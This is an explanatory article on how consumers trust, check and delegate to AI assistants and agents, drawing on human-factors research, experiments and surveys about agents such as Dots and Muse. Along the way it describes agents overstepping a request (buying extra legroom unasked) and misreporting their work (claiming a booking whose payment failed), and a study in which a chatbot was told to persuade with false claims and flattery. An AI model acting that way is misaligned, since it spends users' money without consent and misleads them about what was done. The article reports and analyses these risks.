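# Consumer trust and complacency toward AI assistants that move from suggesting to acting

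## What changes when an assistant acts instead of suggesting?

Until recently, most consumer AI assistants were *suggesting assistants*, which offered information or recommendations and left the action to the user. Since 2025, companies have also sold consumers *agents*, AI systems that act for the user by, for example, sending an email, buying a product, deleting a file or booking a trip. People who use an agent have to supervise what it does as well as judge what it tells them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were examining this kind of supervision in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. Most of the terms below come from their work.

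### Booking a flight twice

Suppose a traveller in Manchester has to be in Lisbon for a wedding on Saturday 12 June and wants to arrive the day before. The AI system she uses makes one mistake by choosing a Saturday flight that lands after the ceremony.

A suggesting assistant names the flight, and the rest of the work is hers. She can catch the wrong date at five points before any money moves:

1. when she reads the assistant's answer;
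2. when she opens the airline's website and enters the travel date herself;
3. when she picks the flight from a list of departure and arrival times;
4. when she types in her name and adds a bag, next to a summary of the trip;
5. when the payment page shows the itinerary and waits for her card number.

The confirmation email gives her a sixth chance to notice the date, though by then she may have to pay to change the ticket. She might miss it every time, but she never has to decide to check it, because she sees it in the course of booking. In four of the five earlier chances, she is looking at the airline's own page rather than the assistant's account of it.

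With an agent, she types the request and the software carries it out. ChatGPT agent, for example, takes screenshots of a browser window and uses them to click buttons and fill out forms, according to an OpenAI help page. The airline's site still displays the date, but only the agent reads it unless she watches. If the agent stops before paying and shows an *approval prompt* (a request that the user allow or deny an action before it runs), she has one chance to catch the mistake, but only if the prompt includes the date. "Flight to Lisbon for the wedding, £142" would not help her. If she has switched on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time, she has no chance before payment and learns of the error from the confirmation email, if she opens it.

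With an agent, the traveller looks over her booking once or not at all, instead of five times. This count doesn't include how often the agent is wrong. People also mistype dates, and a traveller whose agent picks flights more accurately than she does may be better off looking less often. But any checking she does is now a separate task instead of part of making the booking.

An agent can also go wrong in ways that a suggestion cannot. One is *overreach*, an action beyond what the user asked for, such as paying £30 for extra legroom after finding the right flight, or emailing the couple her arrival time. Another is *silent failure*, an error with no visible sign, such as reporting a booking when the payment never went through. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) point out in *Assistant or Actor?* that the user of an agent must judge both whether the output is correct and whether the agent should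 have acted at all. They had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks, including an email to a professor, with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success. The sample was small, and the students were all from one university and largely new to agents, so the study cannot show how common this reaction is.

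### Four stages of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. As Pochampally and colleagues summarise this view, the right amount of automation depends on the function rather than on the system as a whole.

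| Stage | Film recommender | Voice assistant asked about the weather | Agent booking a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Logs what the viewer has watched | Fetches a forecast | Searches airline and travel sites |
| Analysing it | Predicts what the viewer will like | Works out the chance of rain at the user's location | Compares prices, times and the user's calendar |
| Choosing an action | Ranks a shortlist; the viewer picks | Leaves the choice to the user, who decides whether to take an umbrella | Picks the flight |
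| Carrying it out | The viewer presses play | The user takes the umbrella | Fills in the forms and pays |

The boundaries between stages are a little blurred. Autoplay on a streaming service is a small fourth-stage action, since it starts the next episode unless the viewer cancels. Voice assistants have set timers and switched on lights for years, but the user names the exact action and can see or hear the result within a second or two. An agent told to "get me to Lisbon by Friday" chooses among hundreds of possible actions and carries out a series of them, mostly out of the user's sight.

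Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also set out a ten-level scale, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts while ignoring the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. In the Lisbon example, the suggesting assistant is at level 4, the agent with an approval prompt at level 5 and the agent on auto-approve at about level 7. The person has the final say at both levels 4 and 5, but the traveller looks at the airline's own pages four times at level 4 and not at all at level 5. Failures tend to have worse consequences when automation extends to the later stages, so a system's level affects safety as well as convenience.

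Newer agents also set the task, which comes before the first of the four stages. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes its agent noticing, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checking the store's price-match policy, and starting a refund request once the user approves. The agent gathers the information, analyzes it and chooses an action, then asks for approval before the fourth stage, carrying the action out.

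### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as an attitude of expecting another person or machine to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. They traced trust to beliefs about a system's performance (how well it does the task), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it). One of these beliefs can change without the others. For example, Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A user who learns this may start to wonder about Muse's purpose even if it has never bought the wrong thing.

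*Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting what a system offers or delegating a task to it, whether or not the person says they trust it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but so do time pressure and the lack of an alternative. A driver whose navigation app has twice sent her down a closed road may say she distrusts it, yet follow every turn it gives when she is late in an unfamiliar town with no other map. A survey would record her as distrusting the app even though its logs showed complete reliance. People can also trust a system without relying on it, as when a viewer who thinks highly of a service's recommendations ignores them because he already knows what he wants to watch.

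*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Suppose a booking agent gets 99 of 100 simple return trips right but only 80 of 100 trips with several stops. A user with calibrated trust expects more of it on simple trips. Someone who is equally confident about both kinds overtrusts the agent on complicated trips, and someone who abandons it after one bad connection probably undertrusts it on simple ones. A single question such as "How much do you trust this assistant?" doesn't measure trust in the agent separately for each kind of trip.

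*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. A traveller whose agent has booked nine trips correctly may be complacent if she approves the tenth without reading the date. This depends on the agent's record and on how much harm a mistake would do, since some systems fail so rarely or so harmlessly that close monitoring would waste her time. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much checking is enough before they can call anyone complacent.

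*Automation bias* is relying on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, airport staff in Lisbon announce a strike, the agent sends no alert, and the traveller does not check the news as she once would have. It also leads to *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on wrong output despite having better evidence at hand. The traveller might approve the Saturday flight the agent proposes, although the ceremony time on the invitation on her fridge shows that the flight is wrong. Automation bias affects people's decisions and is distinct from complacency, which is about how closely they watch, though the two often occur together.

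The second kind of error is harder to apply to agents because it requires a person to act, and under auto-approve she does nothing. Once the agent buys the Saturday ticket, the only mistake she can still make is failing to notice in time.

### What consumer agents can do, and for how many people

By December 2026 two of the largest technology companies had made general-purpose agents available to ordinary consumers. OpenAI launched Dots, which it describes as "always-on agents", on 29 September (*Introducing dots*). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). OpenAI lists travel arrangements among the tasks Dots can do, CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. At first only Pro subscribers could use Dots, but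 on 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that Plus users in the United States can complete purchases that they approve inside ChatGPT. Both additions matter for the Lisbon trip.

Meta released Muse with a free tier on 8 September, three weeks before Dots. Muse sends emails, books travel, fills out forms and makes purchases, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

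How much these agents do without asking depends on the product and its settings. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action will start approving by reflex, Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Researchers call this *approval fatigue*. To avoid it, Meta requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. Sending an email and making a purchase count as sensitive, and a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. "Muse can and will still make mistakes," writes Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice president who worked on Muse, in *How We Built Safety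 Into Muse* (2026), though he expects the safeguards to make them rarer and less damaging.

*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that OpenAI has users define what their dots may do on their own, partly through a feature called Custom Rules, and adds a separate check before a dot acts. For apps that people connect to ChatGPT, the settings include "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking. Workplace accounts can also have a setting that lets OpenAI's software approve low-risk actions automatically. With "full access" in the ChatGPT desktop app, the software can edit any file on the computer and run commands without approval, which OpenAI warns significantly increases the risk of data loss. Users of Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, can approve each action, let the software review its own actions and pause when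 it needs to ask, or have it skip approvals entirely.

The computer scientists Michael and Roesner (2026) tested how such settings worked in five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026, before Dots and Muse came out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that the products tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic review that gave users little insight or control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operated a remote browser that could do things like book a flight, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

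The public figures on use mostly concern Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some weeks after the launch, however, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way each week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. None of these counts separates people who let Muse act from people who only ask it questions.

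Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily. Among engaged users who had bought things through it, more than a quarter spent over $200 on an average purchase. Many had also connected their email or calendars, which he took as a sign of trust in Muse's security, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. The purchases and connected inboxes are good evidence of reliance but weaker evidence of trust, because an agent cannot manage email without access to the inbox, and a user who wants that help has to grant access even if she is uneasy about it.

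## Why do people accept recommendations and voice assistants with little checking?

People rarely read a review before playing a suggested film, or look up a second forecast after asking a smart speaker whether it will rain. Researchers have offered several explanations, some supported by large experiments and others based mainly on interviews and surveys. These explanations address both why people believe what a machine tells them and why they keep using it whatever they believe.

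### Mistakes are cheap and checking takes effort

Accepting a recommendation without checking it is reasonable when a mistake does little harm. A viewer who starts a bad film loses perhaps ten minutes before she gives up and picks another. Reading reviews first would take about as long, and she would have to do it for every film, including those she would have enjoyed anyway.

People's choices across different tasks fit this explanation loosely. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps and millions of Americans use dating sites that match them by algorithm, but that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions. A wrong turn is easier to undo than a wrong operation, but medicine differs from navigation in many other ways, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of the stakes. In experiments, which come closer to isolating it, people rely less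 on wrong AI advice when checking it becomes more worthwhile to them, according to a research summary in *Is That Clear?* (2026).

People also avoid mental effort because they dislike it. Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found this dislike across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. In the same article, Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist in Milan, says consumers usually abandon products that make them think hard, even when the thinking would improve their decisions.

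The largest direct test of how effort affects checking is an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) and cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the mistakes. To reject a figure, some participants only had to click "incorrect", while others, chosen at random, also had to type in the right one.

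Participants who had to type a number rejected fewer figures and missed more of the AI's mistakes, as one would expect if they were avoiding a chore. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds, attitudes and time on the task. These participants may have rejected fewer correct figures because they had to find the right number in the table before typing it, and sometimes saw that the AI had it right. The experiment is good evidence that a small chore makes people accept more of what a machine offers, but much weaker evidence that it makes their judgement worse.

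Beck and colleagues offered half the participants an extra £0.75, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but the offer did not measurably improve accuracy. A slim chance of 75p is a weak incentive, so people might still take more care over a £142 flight. Attitudes mattered more than the bonus. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, and those who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors than the sceptics did.

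People also missed some mistakes even when they were checking for them. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules about which emissions count. They spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Many probably missed the rule-breaking figures because they hadn't understood the rules, so more effort might not have helped.

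### The list decides what people consider

A recommender selects which films viewers see before they choose one. *The Netflix Recommender System*, a 2015 paper by Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix, reports that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed on Netflix, and search accounted for the rest. That figure partly reflects the design of the home screen, where nearly everything shown is a recommendation and searching takes extra work, so it may overstate how much viewers trust the recommender.

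An option's position on a list also influences whether people choose it. For the 2007 paper *In Google We Trust*, Bing Pan and colleagues reordered some Google search results and tracked college students' eyes as they used the site. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the text beneath them was less relevant to the question. They relied on Google's ranking instead of their own reading, a mild form of automation bias. Smart speaker users have even less to compare, since the device usually reads out one answer and they have to ask again to hear another.

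People are more likely to accept suggestions that software has already filled in than suggestions they must pick themselves. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinicians labelled the medical concepts in patients' notes. When the software displayed ten possible labels and the right one was among them, clinicians took a median of two seconds to choose it, and they produced 12% more labels than they did without help. They generally learned when to ignore the list. But when the software filled in the labels in advance, they left improper ones in place and added fewer of their own.

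Most commercial AI writing tools let users accept all suggested changes at once by default, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026). A user who does so makes one decision about the whole batch and may not have read every change.

### People rarely find out what they missed

A viewer who enjoys a suggested film knows that the suggestion worked, but not whether she would have enjoyed one further down the list more. Wrong answers to factual questions can be just as hard to notice. Someone who asks a smart speaker when a bridge opened and repeats the wrong year may never learn of the mistake.

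Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this lack of feedback matters. Undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, they told it to disagree with every student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and some never did.

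The table gives the share of students who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Question in the fifth conversation | Chatbot's record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| One the student was unsure about | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
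| One the student had confidently got right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them, but most still deferred to it on questions they were unsure about. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to how much students relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last column is small enough to be chance. Students relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, rather than gradually coming to trust it, and pulled back only when they saw it fail.

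The students who got no feedback on the questions they were unsure about still noticed some difference between the chatbots. After the last conversation, they rated how often the chatbot had been wrong on a seven-point scale, giving the always-wrong version 4.0 and the always-right version 3.0. Yet they had followed both about equally often in that conversation. A researcher who had only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the students were adjusting their reliance to the chatbot's quality.

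These percentages don't measure how often people accept wrong answers at home, because Jones and colleagues told students not to look anything up and told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could, with false information if necessary. Ordinary assistants aren't given those instructions, and their users can check answers elsewhere. The effect of feedback applies more readily to everyday life, because most people who ask for a film or a fact never get feedback.

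People often don't check an AI's answers even when they are free to. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which participants used a chatbot with a search engine on the same screen, and researchers had planted plausible false statements in the chatbot's answers. The 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Those who absorbed the most false information tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. Some hesitated over a false statement and then used it anyway. In another experiment, people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less than others and did worse, according to a review in *The Decision to Verify* (2026).

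### People bring social habits to machines that talk

Questioning a person's answer can feel rude, and some of that reluctance may carry over to machines. In 2000 Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know a computer isn't a person. In one experiment they reviewed, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. In other experiments, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices.

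These experiments support the explanation only indirectly, because people can be polite to a machine without believing it. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023, she found that people were no longer polite to desktop computers. She suggested that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, which could include today's chatbots.

Conversation makes a machine more persuasive. Jones and colleagues gave some students a chatbot to talk to and others a single line stating which answer was correct. The conversation changed the minds of 42% of students, and the single line changed the minds of 17%. However, the students may have responded to the arguments in the conversation rather than to any feeling of company. In the same research, flattery was the tactic most often associated with success, which fits the social explanation. But chatbots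 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, even though 94% of the people who talked to a chatbot could tell that it was one, which fits that explanation less well. The chatbots' messages were also about four times as long as the humans'.

Fluent answers may explain this lack of checking better than politeness does. Several participants in a study covered by *The Decision to Verify* considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". People who mainly used chatbots were also more confident, even when they were often wrong.

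### Some users have given up on controlling their data

People who use a voice assistant may accept its makers' data collection because they see no way to stop it. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe people as digitally resigned when they want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider resignation a rational response and argue that companies encourage it, for example by using jargon to describe what they do with data. In a 2015 survey of 1,506 American adults by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little.

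For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Josephine Lau, Benjamin Zimmerman and Florian Schaub interviewed 17 smart-speaker owners, who also kept diaries, and 17 people who did not use a speaker. The owners voiced few worries about privacy, often for reasons that showed they did not fully understand the risks, and they rarely used the privacy controls. Many of the non-users saw no use for a speaker or distrusted the companies that made them. The sample is small, but it suggests that any survey of smart-speaker owners leaves out people who were too wary to buy one.

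Resignation about data collection explains why people keep a voice assistant in the kitchen, but not why they believe its weather forecast. An owner can be resigned about her data and sure that the forecast is right, and she can be correct about both.

### Do people prefer advice from algorithms or from people?

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to have opposite results. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off his actual weight, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people.

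The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0% and one who adopts it completely scores 100%. The average was 45% for advice from the algorithm and 30% for advice from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The gap was similar when 215 people predicted songs' positions in the charts (37% against 21%) and when 286 people predicted how much one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

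Their expectation probably came partly from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,400 people in all. Participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked for departing airline passengers. In most of the studies, some people first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, some made their own forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

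The model was always more accurate than the human forecasters, whose errors were 15–29% larger on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, this was clearly true even of people who had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

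Much of the conflict comes from differences in what participants had seen. Those in the study by Logg and colleagues had no chance to see the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues also point out that people in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. High expectations may explain the later disappointment. In the largest of the 2015 studies, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen it work expected 15. It got about six right.

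Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments comparing chatbots with human advisers. All participants learned the correct answers as they went along. A chatbot that had always been right persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness far more than the humans', mainly because people had trusted it so much more to begin with.

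People can also react to errors too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore bid too little at every error rate, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. Some may have been cautious because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

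People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Most participants in the 2015 studies chose between a model and their own forecasts, and people tend to overrate their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than someone else's. Professionals who made forecasts for a living also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

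The type of task also matters. Consumers are generally reluctant to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, as Dietvorst and Bartels note. Earlier studies cited by Logg and colleagues found that people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes. The songs experiment doesn't contradict this, because a song's chart position is a fact about what other people like, whereas a film recommendation is about one's own taste. People may prefer a friend's film suggestion but still take the streaming service's because the service is available when they are choosing and the friend isn't.

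Assistants that only suggest have another advantage because users still make the final decision. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. A viewer can skip a suggested film, but someone whose agent runs on auto-approve has given up that control for the actions the setting covers.

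### How much do people accept without scrutiny?

People do scrutinize recommendations to some extent. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, a typical Netflix member looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail, and lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds. The service counts the film a member watches as a success for the recommender, even if she passed over 19 other recommendations to choose it.

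People also underuse good advice. In the weight-guessing experiment, participants moved their guesses less than halfway towards an almost perfect answer, even when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. Experimenters made some participants more conscious of how they came across, and this group followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. The answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time.

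Some acceptance therefore reflects a judgement that little is at stake, but an experiment on hiring suggests that people don't always become much more careful when a decision matters. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of one race. Without recommendations, participants' choices showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), even though they had the candidates' CVs in front of them. No real person's job depended on these choices, so participants may have been less careful than an employer would be.

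## Do people who trust an assistant's advice also trust it to act?

Many people who ask an assistant what to buy will not let it buy for them. Smart speakers gave an early sign of this, because owners could both ask about a product and order it on the same device.

### Shopping by voice

In August 2018 The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa speakers had bought anything by voice that year. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) reports that Amazon had sold about 50 million of the speakers, and that 90% of those who tried buying by voice did not try again. The numbers came from two people who knew Amazon's internal data. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but offered no others. TechRadar's *Do you use Amazon Alexa to buy stuff?* (2018) adds that about 20% of owners made shopping-related requests. TWICE gives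 tracking an order and asking about promotions as examples.

The only figure Amazon made public was that "millions" of customers used Alexa to shop. Since 2% of 50 million is one million, either the leaked figure was too low or Amazon was also counting people who looked without buying. Surveys were ambiguous in the same way, because someone who asks her speaker where a parcel is may well tell a pollster that she shops with it. Adobe Analytics found that 22% of smart-speaker owners used their devices for shopping, according to strategy+business' *Shopping by Voice a Hard Sell for Consumers*. That is eleven times the leaked figure for purchases but very close to the one for shopping requests.

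Low sales by voice could have causes other than distrust, though. A speaker without a screen can't show a photograph or let a buyer skim reviews. It may also lead to purchases on other devices. In *The Effect of Voice AI on Consumer Purchase and Search Behavior*, Sun used purchase records from the Chinese retailer Alibaba and found that customers spent 19.5% more after adopting a voice shopping device. They also browsed 13.6% more pages, so some may have heard about a product from the device and then bought it on a phone.

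Voice shopping has grown since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. Amazon said in May 2026 that customers with Alexa+, the newer AI version of the assistant, completed purchases on its Echo Show screens at three times the rate of customers with the original Alexa. It didn't give the original rate, and if that was 2%, tripling it would give 6%. More than 350 million people used Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, in the year to mid-2026, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026), but that total includes anyone who asked it a question.

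### Why surveys about agents disagree

In 2026 companies published surveys showing that most people would let an AI agent shop for them, and others showing that most would not. The most widely reported was Accenture's. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, describe how the consulting firm questioned 25,590 people in 16 countries online in January. Respondents considered increasing degrees of delegation:

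- 74% would have an agent carry out a specific instruction, such as returning some shoes, renewing a subscription or reordering a product.
- 32% would let it choose a product within limits they had set, then check the choice and approve the payment.
- 9% would let it choose and pay without asking them.

The 9% figure varied by type of purchase, from 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts to 7% for the least popular category. People also wanted to make some decisions within a purchase themselves. One interviewee in Hong Kong was happy for an agent to handle plane tickets but wanted to choose the seat.

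Press coverage blurred these levels. The Diplomat's *Accenture study* (2026) ran under a headline saying that 74% of consumers were "ready to let an AI agent shop on their behalf", which sounds much more like the third level than the first. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* led with a separate Accenture result, also 74%, for people who would sooner trust an AI agent than their best friend to buy something for them. That result is compatible with the 9% because the question was comparative. A person who would let neither her best friend nor an agent use her credit card can still say which she would trust more.

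A less optimistic survey by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, found that 61.5% of consumers had used AI to find products, but 55% were uncomfortable with agents buying for them and 46.5% trusted no company to manage their purchases (Russell, *Survey*). By contrast, 69% of the more than 2,000 Americans surveyed for Croud, a marketing agency, would let AI buy something without approving the transaction themselves. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported this result but warned that Croud had commissioned the research itself and had not given detailed dates or a margin of error.

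Each of these results suits the company that paid for it. Accenture advises retailers on preparing for agents, Croud helps brands sell through new channels, and Riskified's customers worry about fraud. But sponsorship can't explain all of the disagreement, because the polling company YouGov got very different answers in its own surveys. In one, 42% of Americans said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. In another, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable with an agent spending without their final approval. 56% said they would not let AI shop for them at all and 24% wanted to approve every purchase, which leaves about 20% who would let it spend some money without approval, including 10% who would let it spend more than $25.

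Much of the difference comes from whether people expect to approve purchases. Those who want an agent to buy things but expect to confirm each order can truthfully answer "likely" to the first question and are among the 24% in the second. In a YouGov survey covered by EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*, 28% of likely users said they would need to approve every purchase, however small.

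Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying by itself, even if they could set spending limits first. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) cites a survey in which 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

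The table puts the questions in order of how many people agreed.

| Source | What people would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | An agent carrying out a specific instruction | 74% |
| ConsumerAffairs, on Croud's survey | AI buying something without approval of that transaction | 69% |
| YouGov | AI making purchases for them ("very" or "somewhat likely") | 42% |
| Wright and colleagues | An agent choosing, with the user approving payment | 32% |
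| Wahba | AI handling transactions | 23% |
| YouGov | An agent spending any amount without final approval | about 20% |
| Wright and colleagues | An agent choosing and paying without asking | 9% |

Croud's 69% differs from the other results because most people agreed even though the question ruled out approval. The word "something" may explain this, since the 69% would include a person who would let AI reorder washing-up liquid and nothing else. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026) has a similar headline, but its survey of 2,299 Americans also found that people set firm limits once money was involved.

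Americans are more comfortable with AI shopping advice than with AI acting on their behalf. In the best comparison, a YouGov poll that asked the same people about both, 65% were comfortable with AI comparing prices across stores and 44% with its product recommendations, but only 14% with AI acting for them. People make the same distinction outside shopping. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that survey respondents were more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than making them alone. For example, 34% would let it assist with hiring if it did not have the final say.

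### What shoppers did

Sales figures support the same conclusion much more strongly. Stripe, a payment company whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to bank accounts, recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. That is about one dollar for every 2,000 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds it had processed over the same days a year earlier (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150, though over half of shoppers had used AI to help them choose.

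These shares are far below even Accenture's 9%, but they don't measure willingness. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots were less than three months old, and most shoppers had probably never set up an agent that could pay. Someone can also be willing to use one but see no reason to. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, said the people who had bought through agents seemed to like it and were apparently coming back. If he is right, agents have so far kept buyers better than Alexa did in 2018.

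An earlier failure shows how easily design problems can be mistaken for distrust. From November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy inside ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that shoppers there were about a third as likely to complete a purchase as those who clicked through to Walmart's website. Most people used ChatGPT to search and compare, and very few bought anything, according to sources relayed by Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*. OpenAI then scaled back the feature.

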